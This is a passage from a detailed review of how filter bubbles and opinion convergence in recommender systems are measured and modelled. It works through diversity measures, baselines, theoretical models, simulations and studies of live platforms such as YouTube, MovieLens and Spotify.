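| Twenty subtopics | 20 | 4 |

Measured by subtopics, the feed has lost four-fifths of its range, though its range of broad categories hasn't changed. If the feed then drops baking, Portugal and the council but shows eight sports equally, the broad measure falls from 4 to 1 while the subtopic measure rises from 4 to 8.

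Real data can produce the same kind of disagreement. Sukiennik and colleagues calculated coverage at three levels of category and found an obvious filter bubble at the top level, none at the second and a minimal one at the third. Li and colleagues calculated coverage from the finest categories but entropy from the broadest, so their two measures can differ because of the categories as well as the formulas.

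Sukiennik and colleagues also classified individual users, counting someone as "in" a bubble in any week when they saw fewer categories than the median user. This rule cannot detect a general narrowing, because if every feed on the service lost half its categories, the same people would still be below the median. The rule also means that no more than half of users can ever be in a bubble, and that someone with a varied feed can count as in one if other people's feeds are more varied.

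Splitting every topic into two equal halves doubles the effective number of topics, as Jost points out, so numbers from different topic lists are not comparable. Even the same method can produce different lists. Lee and colleagues used software that sorts articles into topics automatically. Their main run kept 58 topics, and a second run that differed only in its random starting point kept 72. AI answers increased the effective number of topics in every version of the analysis, but the size of the gain varied. It was 0.97 with the first list and 0.32 with the second. When the researchers limited the comparison to articles and answers that both runs had classified, the gains were 0.36 and 0.47. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from which items each run could classify rather than from the number of topics.

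A measure can depend less on category boundaries if it accounts for how similar topics are. For example, if road cycling and mountain biking have a similarity of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), a feed divided equally between them has 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 1.1, effective topics instead of 2. The result then depends on the similarity scores, which somebody has to choose.

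The variance that Anwar and colleagues use also reflects distance, but it is highest when a feed is split between extremes. If genres are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, a feed split evenly between the two ends has a variance of 0.25, so it scores as twice as diverse as a feed spread equally over five evenly spaced genres, which has a variance of 0.125.

### How easily someone can get out

A feed may be narrow only because the person's tastes are. Measures of escape test for this by changing the person's behaviour and seeing how the selection changes. If the brother starts watching cookery videos and his feed quickly fills with other subjects, its earlier narrowness came more from his viewing habits than from the system.

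Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, propose such a measure and call it Bubble Escape Potential. They used a language model to play 200 users, with tastes based on real people's histories, and ran each of them through eight rounds of recommendations twice. In one run, the simulated users tried to broaden their range by choosing some items that did not match their tastes. In the other, they relied on the recommender and their existing tastes. For each round, the measure is

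(total categories shown to the exploring users) ÷ (total categories shown to the passive users),

where each user's categories are counted separately. The final score is the average over all rounds. A score of 1 means that exploring did nothing to widen the selection, and a higher score means that escape was easier.

One result raises doubts about the measure. On a set of film ratings, a recommender that picked films at random scored 1.35, and an accurate one called TiCoSeRec scored 1.24. The random recommender ought to score close to 1, because its picks don't depend on what users do. It probably scored higher because the exploring users were also set to be as active as possible, so they would have looked at more pages and therefore seen more categories. If so, part of every score reflects how much the users saw rather than how the system responded to them.

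A ratio can also fall when everyone's selection widens. If explorers see three categories and passive users see two, the score is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. Adding the same two new categories to both selections lowers the score to 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, which looks like a tighter bubble. Feng and colleagues found that replacing up to 30 per cent of recommendations with random items slightly lowered the score, and concluded that mild randomness is ineffective against filter bubbles. At least some of that drop might have come from selections widening in this way.

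In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a different formula and apply it to actual video platforms. They trained software agents to imitate two real viewers. Each agent used a platform normally for 400 steps, then reversed its habits for another 400, watching briefly what it would have watched at length and vice versa. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the category shares in the two phases. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the phases have no category in common. Scores ranged from 0.11 for one agent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to 0.34 for the other on Bilibili.

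This formula measures how much a feed changed, whether or not it widened. A feed that goes from 80 per cent cycling and 20 per cent cookery to the reverse scores 0.28, but it is as narrow as before. Zhao and colleagues also did not run a second copy of each agent that kept its old habits, so some of the change may have happened anyway. They imitated only two viewers, so any ranking of platforms is tentative at best.

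*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly recommendations adjust when a person's viewing changes. Pairs of automated accounts first watched the same 30 videos from the history of a real person who watched a lot of far-right content. One account then continued with that history, while its twin switched to the history of someone with moderate tastes. The "forgetting time" is the number of videos the twin watches before its recommendations adjust.

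In the sidebar next to each video, the forgetting time was roughly 30 videos. On the homepage, a few far-right videos were still appearing after 90 videos. When the accounts watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not. The forgetting time on one service can therefore vary with the page and the length of the viewing history. The same procedure could measure escape from a narrow range of topics, by counting the videos watched before the effective number of topics returns to its unpersonalised level.

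### A measure of convergence

For convergence, the items need labels for the position they take, and the calculation has to stay within one issue so that a change of topics does not affect it. A simple measure is

convergence = (share of shown items that agree with the person's view) − (the same share in an unpersonalised baseline).

Suppose the nurse, who supports rent control, sees 40 clips on the subject in her eighth week. Of these, 34 argue for rent control, four argue against it and two are neutral. An unpersonalised feed on the same days also has 40 clips on the subject, with 18 for, 14 against and eight neutral. The share of these clips that agree with her is 85 per cent in her feed and 45 per cent in the unpersonalised one, so convergence is 40 percentage points.

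Without the baseline, the 85 per cent would be hard to interpret. If 80 per cent of the clips in the unpersonalised feed had supported rent control, perhaps because supporters make more videos, personalisation would account for only 5 percentage points.

If the researcher leaves out neutral items, the shares become 34 of 38 and 18 of 32, and convergence drops to about 33 points. Either method is defensible, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

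For an assistant, the items might be the arguments or sources in an answer, which are harder to separate and label than clips.

### Choosing a baseline

Nobody can observe the feed a person would have had without personalisation, so every baseline is a substitute for it. Four are in use or easy to construct:

| Baseline | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same account with personalisation off | Date, location, language and the material available | Whether "off" stops every use of personal data |
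| Fresh account, used at the same time | Date and the material available, plus location if matched | Whether the service gives newcomers a special selection |
| The person's own earlier weeks | Stable traits such as language, home town and long-held interests | Changes in the news, the season, the catalogue or the person's tastes |
| Copy of the account with the opposite stated view | Everything except the view | Which of the two accounts moved away from the middle |

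The most direct test, where a service allows it, is to switch personalisation off and compare the results. *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking* (2022) describes searches with Google's personalisation setting on and off. The results differed little. Google may have personalised little, or the setting may have controlled only part of the personalisation.

A new account avoids relying on the company's setting, but the service starts to learn from the first click, and making an account for every test is laborious. Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead cleared their accounts' watch history between experiments, and found no trace of earlier topics in the first recommendations afterwards.

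Comparing people with their own past requires no test accounts, but the result depends on the starting week. Among new Kuaishou users, Li and colleagues found that diversity rose for about two months and then generally fell. A comparison that starts at the peak will show more narrowing than one that starts in the first week.

Comparing an account with a copy set up to hold the opposite view can detect convergence, but cannot show how much of it occurred in each account. Suppose a copy of the nurse's account is set up to oppose rent control and gets 14 clips for it, 18 against and eight neutral. Supporting clips make up 85 per cent of her selection and 35 per cent of the copy's, a gap of 50 points. They make up 45 per cent of the unpersonalised feed, so her selection moved 40 points towards her view and the copy's moved 10 points towards its own. Without that feed, a researcher could not distinguish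 this from a movement of 25 points in each account.

### Why one unpersonalised run is not enough

Two accounts with no personal history can still get different search results. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists several reasons: search engines constantly update their indexes, their data centres may hold slightly different versions, they adjust results for location, and they test changes on some users. In 2012, Google results also depended on the user's previous search if it was less than about ten minutes old. Someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothes shop "urban outfitters" got results about the chain's shops in Hawaii.

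To separate these effects from personalisation, the researchers recruited 200 Google users to run 80 searches each. Each time a user searched, the researchers sent the same query at the same moment from two nearly unused control accounts. Differences between the control accounts' results showed the level of random variation. A user's results were 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ from a control account's than the control accounts' results were to differ from each other, and the researchers attributed only this excess to personalisation. The same method gave 15.8 points for 100 Bing users. These figures are from 2012 and 2013 and are weak evidence about search today, but the method still applies.

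Random variation also depends on the measure. In a pilot test, two browsers with no history got almost the same set of Google results, with an overlap of 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the results agreed less well, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical order. A difference in ranking is therefore weaker evidence of personalisation than an equally large difference in which links appear.

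Chance matters more when there are few items. If 45 per cent of all available clips support rent control and an unpersonalised feed draws 40 clips at random, the share in that feed will typically differ from 45 per cent by about 8 points. Two such feeds will typically differ from each other by about 11 points. The nurse's 40 points are well outside that range, but a convergence of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting this variation takes at least two unpersonalised runs, and two give only a rough estimate of it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues aimed for three repetitions of each experiment because YouTube gives different recommendations even to accounts with identical histories.

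### Signs of a bubble and their innocent explanations

Most people have no test accounts and can only notice that something about their feed has changed. Some changes are good reasons for suspicion, but each has an innocent explanation to rule out:

- One subject takes over within a few days. There may have been a major news event, such as an election or an earthquake. In that case a fresh account will show the same surge, and both feeds should recover when the story fades.
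- Familiar subjects disappear over several weeks. The season may have changed, as when skiing videos give way to gardening in April. Areeb and colleagues note that people's preferences can vary by week, month, season and year, so the same month of the previous year is a better comparison than the previous month.
- The number of topics falls and stays down. The catalogue may have shrunk, for example because the service lost the rights to show football. A fresh account will then have no football either.
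- One topic's share grows every week, and the person clicks on it more and more. They may have taken up a new hobby. Searches they type themselves, or books they borrow on the subject, would support this explanation because the feed did not select them.

A single low week is weak evidence in any of these cases. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* tracks each measure over many simulated rounds to separate brief fluctuations from lasting trends. A person could do the same by noting the topics of the first 50 items on the same day each week.

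When a feed narrows, the hardest explanation to rule out is that the person has a new hobby. Comparing the feed with a fresh account's doesn't help, because the two will differ whether the system is following a new interest or exaggerating a passing one. Hosseinmardi and colleagues faced a similar problem with people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession and then went on to watch more. Accounts that copied the same history but then followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people chose. The researchers concluded that the bursts reflected a change in what those people wanted. A person can run a cruder test on their own feed by ignoring the new subject for a week or two and checking whether earlier subjects come back.

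## What models and simulations predict

Researchers who model the feedback loop can run it for thousands of rounds and read the simulated person's interests at every step, whereas on a live service they have only the clicks. In the earlier five-topic example, the feed narrowed even though the user's tastes never changed. In most of the models below, the feed also changes the person, and the predictions depend on the rule the modellers chose for that change.

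### Interests that grow with each click

Jiang and colleagues model a single user. Her interest in item a at step t is a number, μₜ(a), which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. The number has no upper or lower limit. An item can be one video or a whole category. In the version they simulate, she clicks on an item with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−μ), which is 50 per cent when her interest is zero. A click raises her interest in the item by a small amount, δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount.

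Suppose δ is 0.01 for both chess and cookery, and her interest starts at 0.5 for chess and −0.5 for cookery. At first she clicks on 62 per cent of chess videos and 38 per cent of cookery videos. She clicks on chess videos more often than she ignores them, so her interest in chess tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. Leaving chance aside, after 500 showings of each she clicks on chess 98 per cent of the time and on cookery 2 per cent.

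Jiang and colleagues call this kind of runaway change degeneracy. They measure it by ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the distance between her current and original interests (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Interests are weakly degenerate if, for any limit, however large, this distance keeps exceeding it, even if it shrinks in between. They are strongly degenerate if, for any limit, the distance eventually exceeds it and stays above it.

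Two theorems give sufficient conditions for a single item that the system keeps showing forever. F(μ, 0) is the probability that interest currently at μ does not rise at the next step.

- Weak degeneracy follows if there is a threshold μ* such that F(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ ≥ μ*, and F(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ μ*. In words, interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling. There is also a technical condition, that F is continuous at a change of zero.
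- Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single step is larger than some constant c, and the average step is above a fixed positive amount d when interest is very high and below −d when it is very low.

The first condition is so mild that it covers people whose interests rarely become strong. For example, if someone tires of things, each click might lower her interest by 0.01 and each showing she ignores might raise it by 0.01. Her interest always has some chance of rising and some chance of falling, so the first theorem applies and her interests count as weakly degenerate. In practice, they would stay within about 0.1 of zero and move far from it only after an extremely long time. The second theorem describes runaway interests, but it has to assume that a strong interest keeps getting stronger.

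The simulation draws each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Jiang and colleagues write that, by the second theorem, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. This is true only of about half the items, those with a positive δ. Interest in items with a negative δ behaves as it does for the person who gets tired.

### Why better prediction can narrow a feed faster

The simulation has 100 items and runs for 5,000 steps, with five items on show at each step. Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing them. From the fastest degeneracy to the slowest, averaged over 30 runs, they were:

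1. The optimal oracle knows δ for every item and shows the five with the highest values.
2. The oracle knows the user's exact current interests and shows her five favourites.
3. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one value at random from each range and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to items it has shown less often and tries every new item before repeating any.
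5. Random selection ignores the user altogether.

With every method except random selection, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks had reinforced most. Random selection also changed the user's interests, but slowly, because each item came up only 5 per cent of the time. With these settings, the long-run formulas in the paper's appendix imply that the optimal oracle changes interests about seven times as fast as random selection.

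Accurate prediction speeds up narrowing because a perfect predictor shows a person exactly the items she is most likely to click on, and her clicks then strengthen those interests. A poor predictor fills many slots with items she ignores. If people's interests do respond to clicks in this way, a company that improves its predictions may narrow its feeds faster without intending to.

Exploration can have the same effect. When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the oracle's estimates, degeneracy sped up. Suppose a user starts with an interest of 0.9 in local news, which barely grows with clicks, and 0.2 in chess, which grows quickly. If five items start above chess, the plain oracle may never show it. With some noise, the system occasionally shows her chess, she clicks on it, and it rises to the top, so the system finds the subject she could become most absorbed in. Larger errors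 slowed degeneracy again because they filled the feed with items that held little interest for the user.

Their proposed remedy is a pool of items that keeps growing. If the pool is fixed, the system must show at least one item repeatedly, and that item may have runaway dynamics. If the pool grows at least in proportion to the number of showings, the system can cap how often it shows any item. They tested this over 10,000 steps, starting with 100 items and growing the pool either slowly, to 600 items, or quickly, at five new items per step, to 50,100. Random selection and UCB kept interests roughly in place even with slow growth, while Thompson sampling needed fast growth. With the two oracles, faster growth slowed the runaway change but did not stop it, because a growing pool is a full remedy only if the system tries new items, and neither oracle makes a point of doing so.

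The new clips that a video service gains every minute may not provide the remedy. The model treats all items as independent, so clicking on one cycling clip does not affect her interest in the next. If she is instead interested in cycling as a subject, a thousand new cycling clips are equivalent to a thousand more showings of the same item. The remedy would then require a steady supply of new subjects, which is much harder to arrange.

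### Preference amplification

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, make a similar objection. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues' theorems assume a system shows an item endlessly, but don't model how the system would come to choose it. Their own model uses matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, s, and the predicted probability of a click is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). In this model, a click on one cycling clip raises the scores of similar clips.

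In this model, the person's likes and dislikes are always stronger than the system predicts. If the system gives an item a 62 per cent chance of a click, a moderately suggestible user clicks on it 79 per cent of the time. The system raises its estimate in response to the extra clicks, but by then her liking has grown again. The same happens in reverse with items she dislikes.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this exchange has only one resting point, where the system's profile of the user is all zeros and she has no preferences. From any other starting point, the profile is expected to grow more pronounced at every step. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every score moves further from zero without changing sign, so her likes and dislikes both grow stronger.

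The result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. If a user always clicks more than the system estimates, the estimate will keep rising, and the model does not allow for users whose tastes stay the same. The growth can also become too slow to matter, because the gap between actual and predicted liking is widest at moderate scores and almost disappears by a score of 3, where the predicted probability of a click is 95 per cent.

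The team ran simulations for 750 rounds, starting with the profiles of the 50 people who had rated the most items in each dataset of film or song ratings. Recommendations became concentrated on the 5 per cent of items most similar to the person's initial profile. The team also simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items, varying the share of one type of objectionable content from 1 per cent down to 0.1 per cent. Users who leaned towards this content became increasingly likely to see it at every level tested. Milder items helped lead users to it, because those who clicked on them had profiles that pointed towards the rarer type.

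Facebook then tried a countermeasure on its video recommender. It selected people for whom borderline nudity had averaged more than 25 per cent of the videos shown over a week. For about 37,000 of them, it multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and it left the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. This suggests that they engaged more with a feed that contained less of what they had been watching. The trial does not show that their preferences had been growing, because cutting the scores would reduce exposure in any case.

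### One opinion and two kinds of article

So far the models concern subjects. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model convergence instead. A reader has an opinion, o, between −1 and 1 on one issue, and every article takes the position p = +1 or p = −1. After each article her opinion becomes

o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t),

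where the three weights add up to 1. The first applies to her initial opinion, which the model calls her prejudice, the second to her current opinion and the third to the article. She clicks with probability ½ + ½·o·p, so a reader at 0.2 clicks on 60 per cent of articles that agree with her and 40 per cent of those that don't. The headline alone influences her, whether or not she clicks.

The recommender never learns her opinion. It shows one article from each side to begin with, then tracks what proportion of each side's articles she has clicked on. From then on it shows the side with the better record with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε. (It explores by choosing at random 2ε of the time, and half of those choices land on the better side anyway.)

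Let the nurse start at 0.2, mildly in favour of rent control, with weights of 0.1 for prejudice, 0.8 for her current opinion and 0.1 for the news, and let ε be 0.05. In the long run her average opinion stops changing, so o = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8·o + 0.1 × (average position of the articles), which gives

o = (0.02 + 0.1 × average position) ÷ 0.2.

On a balanced feed, the articles' average position is 0 and her opinion ends at 0.10. If the recommender settles on articles in favour, it shows them 95 per cent of the time, so the average position is 0.9 and her opinion ends at 0.55. If it settles on articles against, the average is −0.9 and her opinion ends at −0.35. These figures agree with Rossi and colleagues' general formula, (α·o(0) ± γ(1 − 2ε)) ÷ (α + γ).

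The third outcome is possible because the recommender starts with very little data. After one article from each side, there is about a 35 per cent chance that her clicks favour the agreeing side, a 48 per cent chance of a tie and a 16 per cent chance that they favour the opposing side. If the recommender then shows her mostly articles against rent control, her average opinion falls from 0.2 to 0.09 after one article, to 0.002 after two and below zero after three. By then she does prefer the opposing articles, so her new clicks reinforce the recommender's guess, which was wrong at first.

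An early lead is not always final, since in one of the published runs the recommender began with mostly opposing articles and later switched. But Rossi and colleagues' analysis shows that a wrong guess can last whenever the initial opinion is below (γ ÷ α)(1 − 2ε). That threshold is 0.9 in this case, so nearly anyone with these weights could end up on either side. For a reader more attached to her first opinion, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.18. If she starts at 0.2, she can settle only on the side she began on.

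Whether the feed converges on the nurse's views therefore depends on whether a researcher uses the opinion she stated when she joined or the one she holds a year later. In the third outcome, 5 per cent of the articles agree with her original opinion, compared with 50 per cent on a balanced feed, so the feed has moved 45 points away from it. A researcher who surveyed her a year later would conclude that the feed had moved 45 points towards her. A feedback loop driven by clicks can follow the system's early guess about a person rather than anything the person has said.

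More exploration reduces the effect, but at a price:

| ε | Final opinion, agreeing side | Final opinion, opposing side | Click rate, agreeing / opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 75% / 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 59% / 54% |
| 0.50 (balanced) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% / 50% |

Moving from the first row to the second cuts the shift in opinion by 44 per cent, from 0.45 to 0.25 in either direction. It also removes 65 per cent of the extra clicks that personalisation produced on the agreeing side, and a company paid by the click would care more about that loss than about the smaller shift in opinion.

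The available articles cause part of the movement towards the extremes. Both positions lie at the ends of the scale, so any article that matches a moderate reader's leaning also pulls her outwards. If the recommender could show her articles at exactly 0.2, her opinion would stay at 0.2 even though everything she saw agreed with her. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, extended the model to many users, with likes, dislikes, watch time and a range of positions. They found that feeds with many different positions changed opinions little. When there were only a few positions, adding neutral content reduced polarisation, as did giving weight to what was popular with everyone. Populations that started neutral were more easily polarised than those already divided.

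### Shopping and listening records

The models above use invented people, but in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the real Amazon purchases of 1,021 people, covering 1,448 items such as coffee and electrical outlets, and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users, covering 9,254 artists. They trained eight recommenders on the first four months of data, used the next two months to tune and test them, and then simulated 24 months, retraining every month. Each simulated person made as many choices per day as the real person had.

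The adoption rate, set at 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent, determined how often people chose from the recommender's list of 20 items. The rest of the time, they chose for themselves from a set made up of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent items they had often chosen before and 20 per cent items new to them.

Earlier studies had reported the paradox in the title, that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied while making everyone's choices more alike. At the end of the 24 months, the simulation partly reproduced this pattern. On Last.fm, people with higher adoption rates listened to clearly more varied music under all eight recommenders. On Amazon, the gain was small, and some recommenders slightly reduced variety at middling adoption rates. Amazon purchases as a whole became more concentrated on a few items. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell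 equally and approaches 1 when a few take nearly all sales, rose from 0.71 to 0.95 under the recommender with the strongest effect. Under that recommender, raising the adoption rate from 20 to 80 per cent increased coffee purchases by 36 per cent.

Over time, however, individual variety fell at every adoption rate. Both results can be true at once. Suppose that over two years the Gini rises from 0.50 to 0.60 for a listener who ignores recommendations, and from 0.30 to 0.40 for one who follows them all. The second listener has more varied listening throughout, but both have narrowed by the same amount. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion created by looking only at the end point, and that the feedback loop reduces variety whatever the adoption rate.

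The second half of that conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because the adoption rates include zero. If variety also falls for people who never follow a recommendation, the recommender cannot be the whole cause. The rule for independent choices may also contribute, because it keeps offering people what they have chosen before.

The measure may be another reason. It is a Gini coefficient calculated for each person over the items in their history. If purchases accumulate from month to month, as the definition suggests, the coefficient can rise while habits stay the same. For example, someone might buy coffee and one new item every month. After six months, they would have bought coffee six times and six other items once each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.36. After 30 months, it would be 0.47. This increase would count as narrowing, even though the person tried something new every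 month.

The comparison with zero adoption is more useful for judging the effect of the recommender itself, because zero adoption is the closest thing in the simulation to an unpersonalised baseline. In this comparison, recommendations mostly increased variety, though more varied listening did not always mean new artists. Under one recommender on Last.fm, people spread their plays more evenly over artists they already listened to.

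### Readers who never repeat, and shoppers who must choose

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users over 100 rounds and found little narrowing for individual users. The simulation started with ten items and added five each round. An item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's taste, but users have only rough estimates of both. The recommender supplies extra information, such as how many people have consumed the item, and each user picks the item that looks best.

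The three recommenders based on past consumption made users more alike but barely changed the average range of genres each user consumed. Popular items cluster around the most common taste, so people with mainstream tastes ended up with a narrower range and people with unusual tastes with a wider one, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. When the recommender instead told users each item's true genre, they stuck more closely to what they liked and their range shrank. Accurate information also narrows choices with Jiang and colleagues' oracle, but here the users narrowed their own choices.

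This model leaves out the two processes that drive the other models. Tastes are fixed, and nobody can consume the same item twice, while five new items arrive every round, which is close to the growing pool that Jiang and colleagues recommend. Their theory would predict little individual narrowing under those conditions, as this model found, so the two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest.

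Simulations can also use a language model as the user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* simulated 4,905 shoppers choosing office products and 19,412 choosing toys over 15 cycles. The language model Qwen3-8B played each shopper, using a profile based on a real Amazon customer's history, a memory of the shopper's last five choices, and a summary of the shopper's preferences that it rewrote every five cycles. In each cycle, the recommender showed five items, the shopper picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the results.

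One study compared two conventional recommenders, which score items individually, with two generative ones, which give each item a sequence of codes and then generate the codes of the items to show. The entropy of the categories shown, a measure of their variety, fell in most cases. Early on, it fell fastest under the conventional recommenders. One clear exception was the generative recommender OneRec, which kept entropy at about one and a half times its starting level for toys sorted into the finest categories.

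The codes showed a narrowing that categories can miss. Under the other generative recommender, TIGER, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27 per cent of the office products shown in the first cycle and 87 per cent in the last. The entropy of the first code, which marks a broad region of the catalogue, fell by 54 per cent. The entropy of the third and finest code fell by 13 per cent, so a shopper would still have seen different products, but from far fewer parts of the catalogue.

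It is unclear how much of this would happen with human shoppers. The researchers did not check their simulated shoppers' choices against real behaviour, and ran each set-up only once. The simulated shoppers also had to pick one of the five items every time. A person who is tired of seeing staplers can close the page, and the service can learn from that, but a simulated shopper shown five staplers had to choose one, and the recommender counted that choice as a sign of interest. The comparison between the four recommenders is more reliable than the estimate of how much they narrow choices, because all four were tested with the same kind of shopper. With only one run each, however, even the ranking could be partly luck.

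### Changing the assumptions

Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems still hold without the model's weakest-sounding assumption, that interests have no limits. Interest can instead stay between two fixed values, as the probability of a click does, if degeneracy is redefined as movement towards the ends of the range.

Whether interest stops growing before it reaches an extreme matters much more. An appendix to the paper models interest in an item that the system keeps showing with the rule μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)·μₜ + b. If k is positive, interest almost always grows or falls without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b ÷ k, however often the item appears. For example, with k = −0.1 and b = 0.05, an interest that starts at 2 falls to about 1.0 after ten showings and eventually settles at 0.5.

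Preventing runaway growth in a person's interests keeps those interests stable, but the feed can still be narrow. Once every interest has settled, an oracle recommender that always shows the five strongest will keep showing the same five items, those with the highest resting levels.

Boredom widens a feed only when it makes a favourite less appealing than the alternatives. For about half the items in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, clicking reduced the user's interest. The feed narrowed anyway, because the oracle recommender dropped those items and settled on five that the user didn't tire of. If the user tired of everything, the recommender would rotate among dozens of items. Whether a feed narrows may therefore depend less on whether people get bored in general than on whether a few subjects never bore them.

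Reading outside the feed quickly weakens the effect in Rossi and colleagues' model. If half of the nurse's articles come from the feed and half from balanced sources elsewhere, her final opinion is 0.325 when the feed settles on the side she agrees with and −0.125 when it settles on the other, compared with 0.55 and −0.35 when all her reading comes from the feed. If the feed supplies less than about 22 per cent of her reading, it cannot stay on the side she disagrees with. Her opinion remains positive, so she keeps clicking more often on articles in favour of rent control, and the recommender eventually switches to that side. The feed can still be one-sided, with 95 per cent of its articles in favour of rent control, but this matches her own preference.

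## What records and test accounts show on live platforms

A modeller has to decide in advance how a simulated person's tastes will change, but researchers who study live platforms can observe what happens, using records or test accounts. Records show what real people watched, played or rated, but each entry depends on both what the system offered and what the person picked. Test accounts are automated profiles with scripted interests, such as one that watches every cooking video and skips everything else. The researcher fixes their behaviour, so any change in the feed must come from the platform or its supply of material, but few people behave like these accounts.

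### Film ratings on MovieLens

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) was, as far as its authors knew, the first paper to measure the filter bubble's effect on content diversity for individuals. They used records from MovieLens, a site run by University of Minnesota researchers, where people rate films and get suggestions based on the ratings of others with similar tastes. They measured how similar two films were using the "tag genome", which rates how strongly each of a long list of tags applies to a film.

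Nguyen (2014), the lead author, explains in a blog post how the team prepared each person's rating history. They dropped the first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn about the newcomer. They also dropped ratings from the next three months, when people might still have been rating films they had watched before joining. They divided the rest into blocks of ten and compared a Following group, who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, with an Ignoring group, who had never taken any.

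Over time, MovieLens recommended a slightly narrower set of films to its users, and the films they rated also became more alike. But the narrowing was smaller among users who followed recommendations than among those who ignored them, and the users who followed them also gave films higher ratings. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences", and that a recommender can help people keep a wider range than they would without it.

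Writers often quote the MovieLens study's first result without its second, that people's choices narrow even without recommendations. This omission makes the recommender look like the cause of the narrowing. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* offers a model to explain why narrowing happens without recommendations, and *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites the MovieLens study as evidence of it.

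The second result is weaker than it looks because people sorted themselves into the two groups. Those who try a website's suggestions may be more curious about films in general, and might have kept a wider range anyway. The study also can't detect early narrowing, since it excludes everyone's first three months. But a falling range alone doesn't prove that a recommender caused it, because the range also fell among people who never followed its advice.

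### News and music

Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, asked how different recommendation rules would affect the variety of news. They took 1,000 articles that the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* published in September 2016, and simulated which three others the site would recommend beside each one. Two of the rules used the reading histories of 500 real users. For every recommendation, the researchers measured how far its topic was from that of the article on screen:

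| Rule for choosing recommendations | Average topic distance |
|---|---|
| What readers with similar histories read | 116.0 |
| Random choice | 114.6 |
| Similarity to the reader's past articles | 96.2 |
| Overall popularity | 95.6 |
| Similarity to the article on screen | 94.4 |
| The newspaper's editors | 91.3 |
| What other readers of the same article read | 90.0 |

A personalised rule produced the most varied recommendations, beating the human editors by 27 per cent. This finding was useful because people at the time often discussed "the algorithm" as if there were only one. But the study compared recommendations with the article being read, not with the person's usual reading, which seriously limits it as evidence about individual filter bubbles. If a football fan opens an article about pensions and the site recommends three about football, these score as diverse even though the fan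 is getting more of the same. Möller and colleagues also simulated only one round of recommendations. They warned that with repeated feedback, scarce topics would become scarcer unless the system protected them.

Records from Spotify suggest the opposite. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) uses data on more than 100 million people who played songs about 70 billion times over 28 days in July 2019. The researchers analysed paying subscribers because the free version restricts what people can choose. They counted a play as user-driven if it came from a search, the person's own collection or another user's playlist, and as algorithm-driven if it came from a personalised playlist, one of Spotify's curated playlists or an automatic radio station.

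Their measure of range places songs close together in a space if they often appear on the same playlists. A person's score is the average cosine similarity between each song they played and the centre of all those songs. The score is 1 if every song points in the same direction, and lower if the songs are spread out.

For the vast majority of subscribers, algorithm-driven listening was less diverse than user-driven listening. A higher score means less diversity, but the score also rises when there are few songs. Four unrelated songs score 0.5, while a hundred score 0.1. The average person in the data played about 700 songs in the period, so this probably matters only for people who rarely used one of the two kinds of listening.

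Recommendations can widen what a person hears overall even if they are less varied than the person's own choices. Suppose a listener plays 80 songs of their own choice, split equally among four genres, and 20 recommended songs, all from a fifth. The chosen songs have four effective genres and the recommended songs have one, but all 100 songs together have five. The lower variety of recommended listening therefore doesn't contradict the MovieLens result, which concerns everything a person rated.

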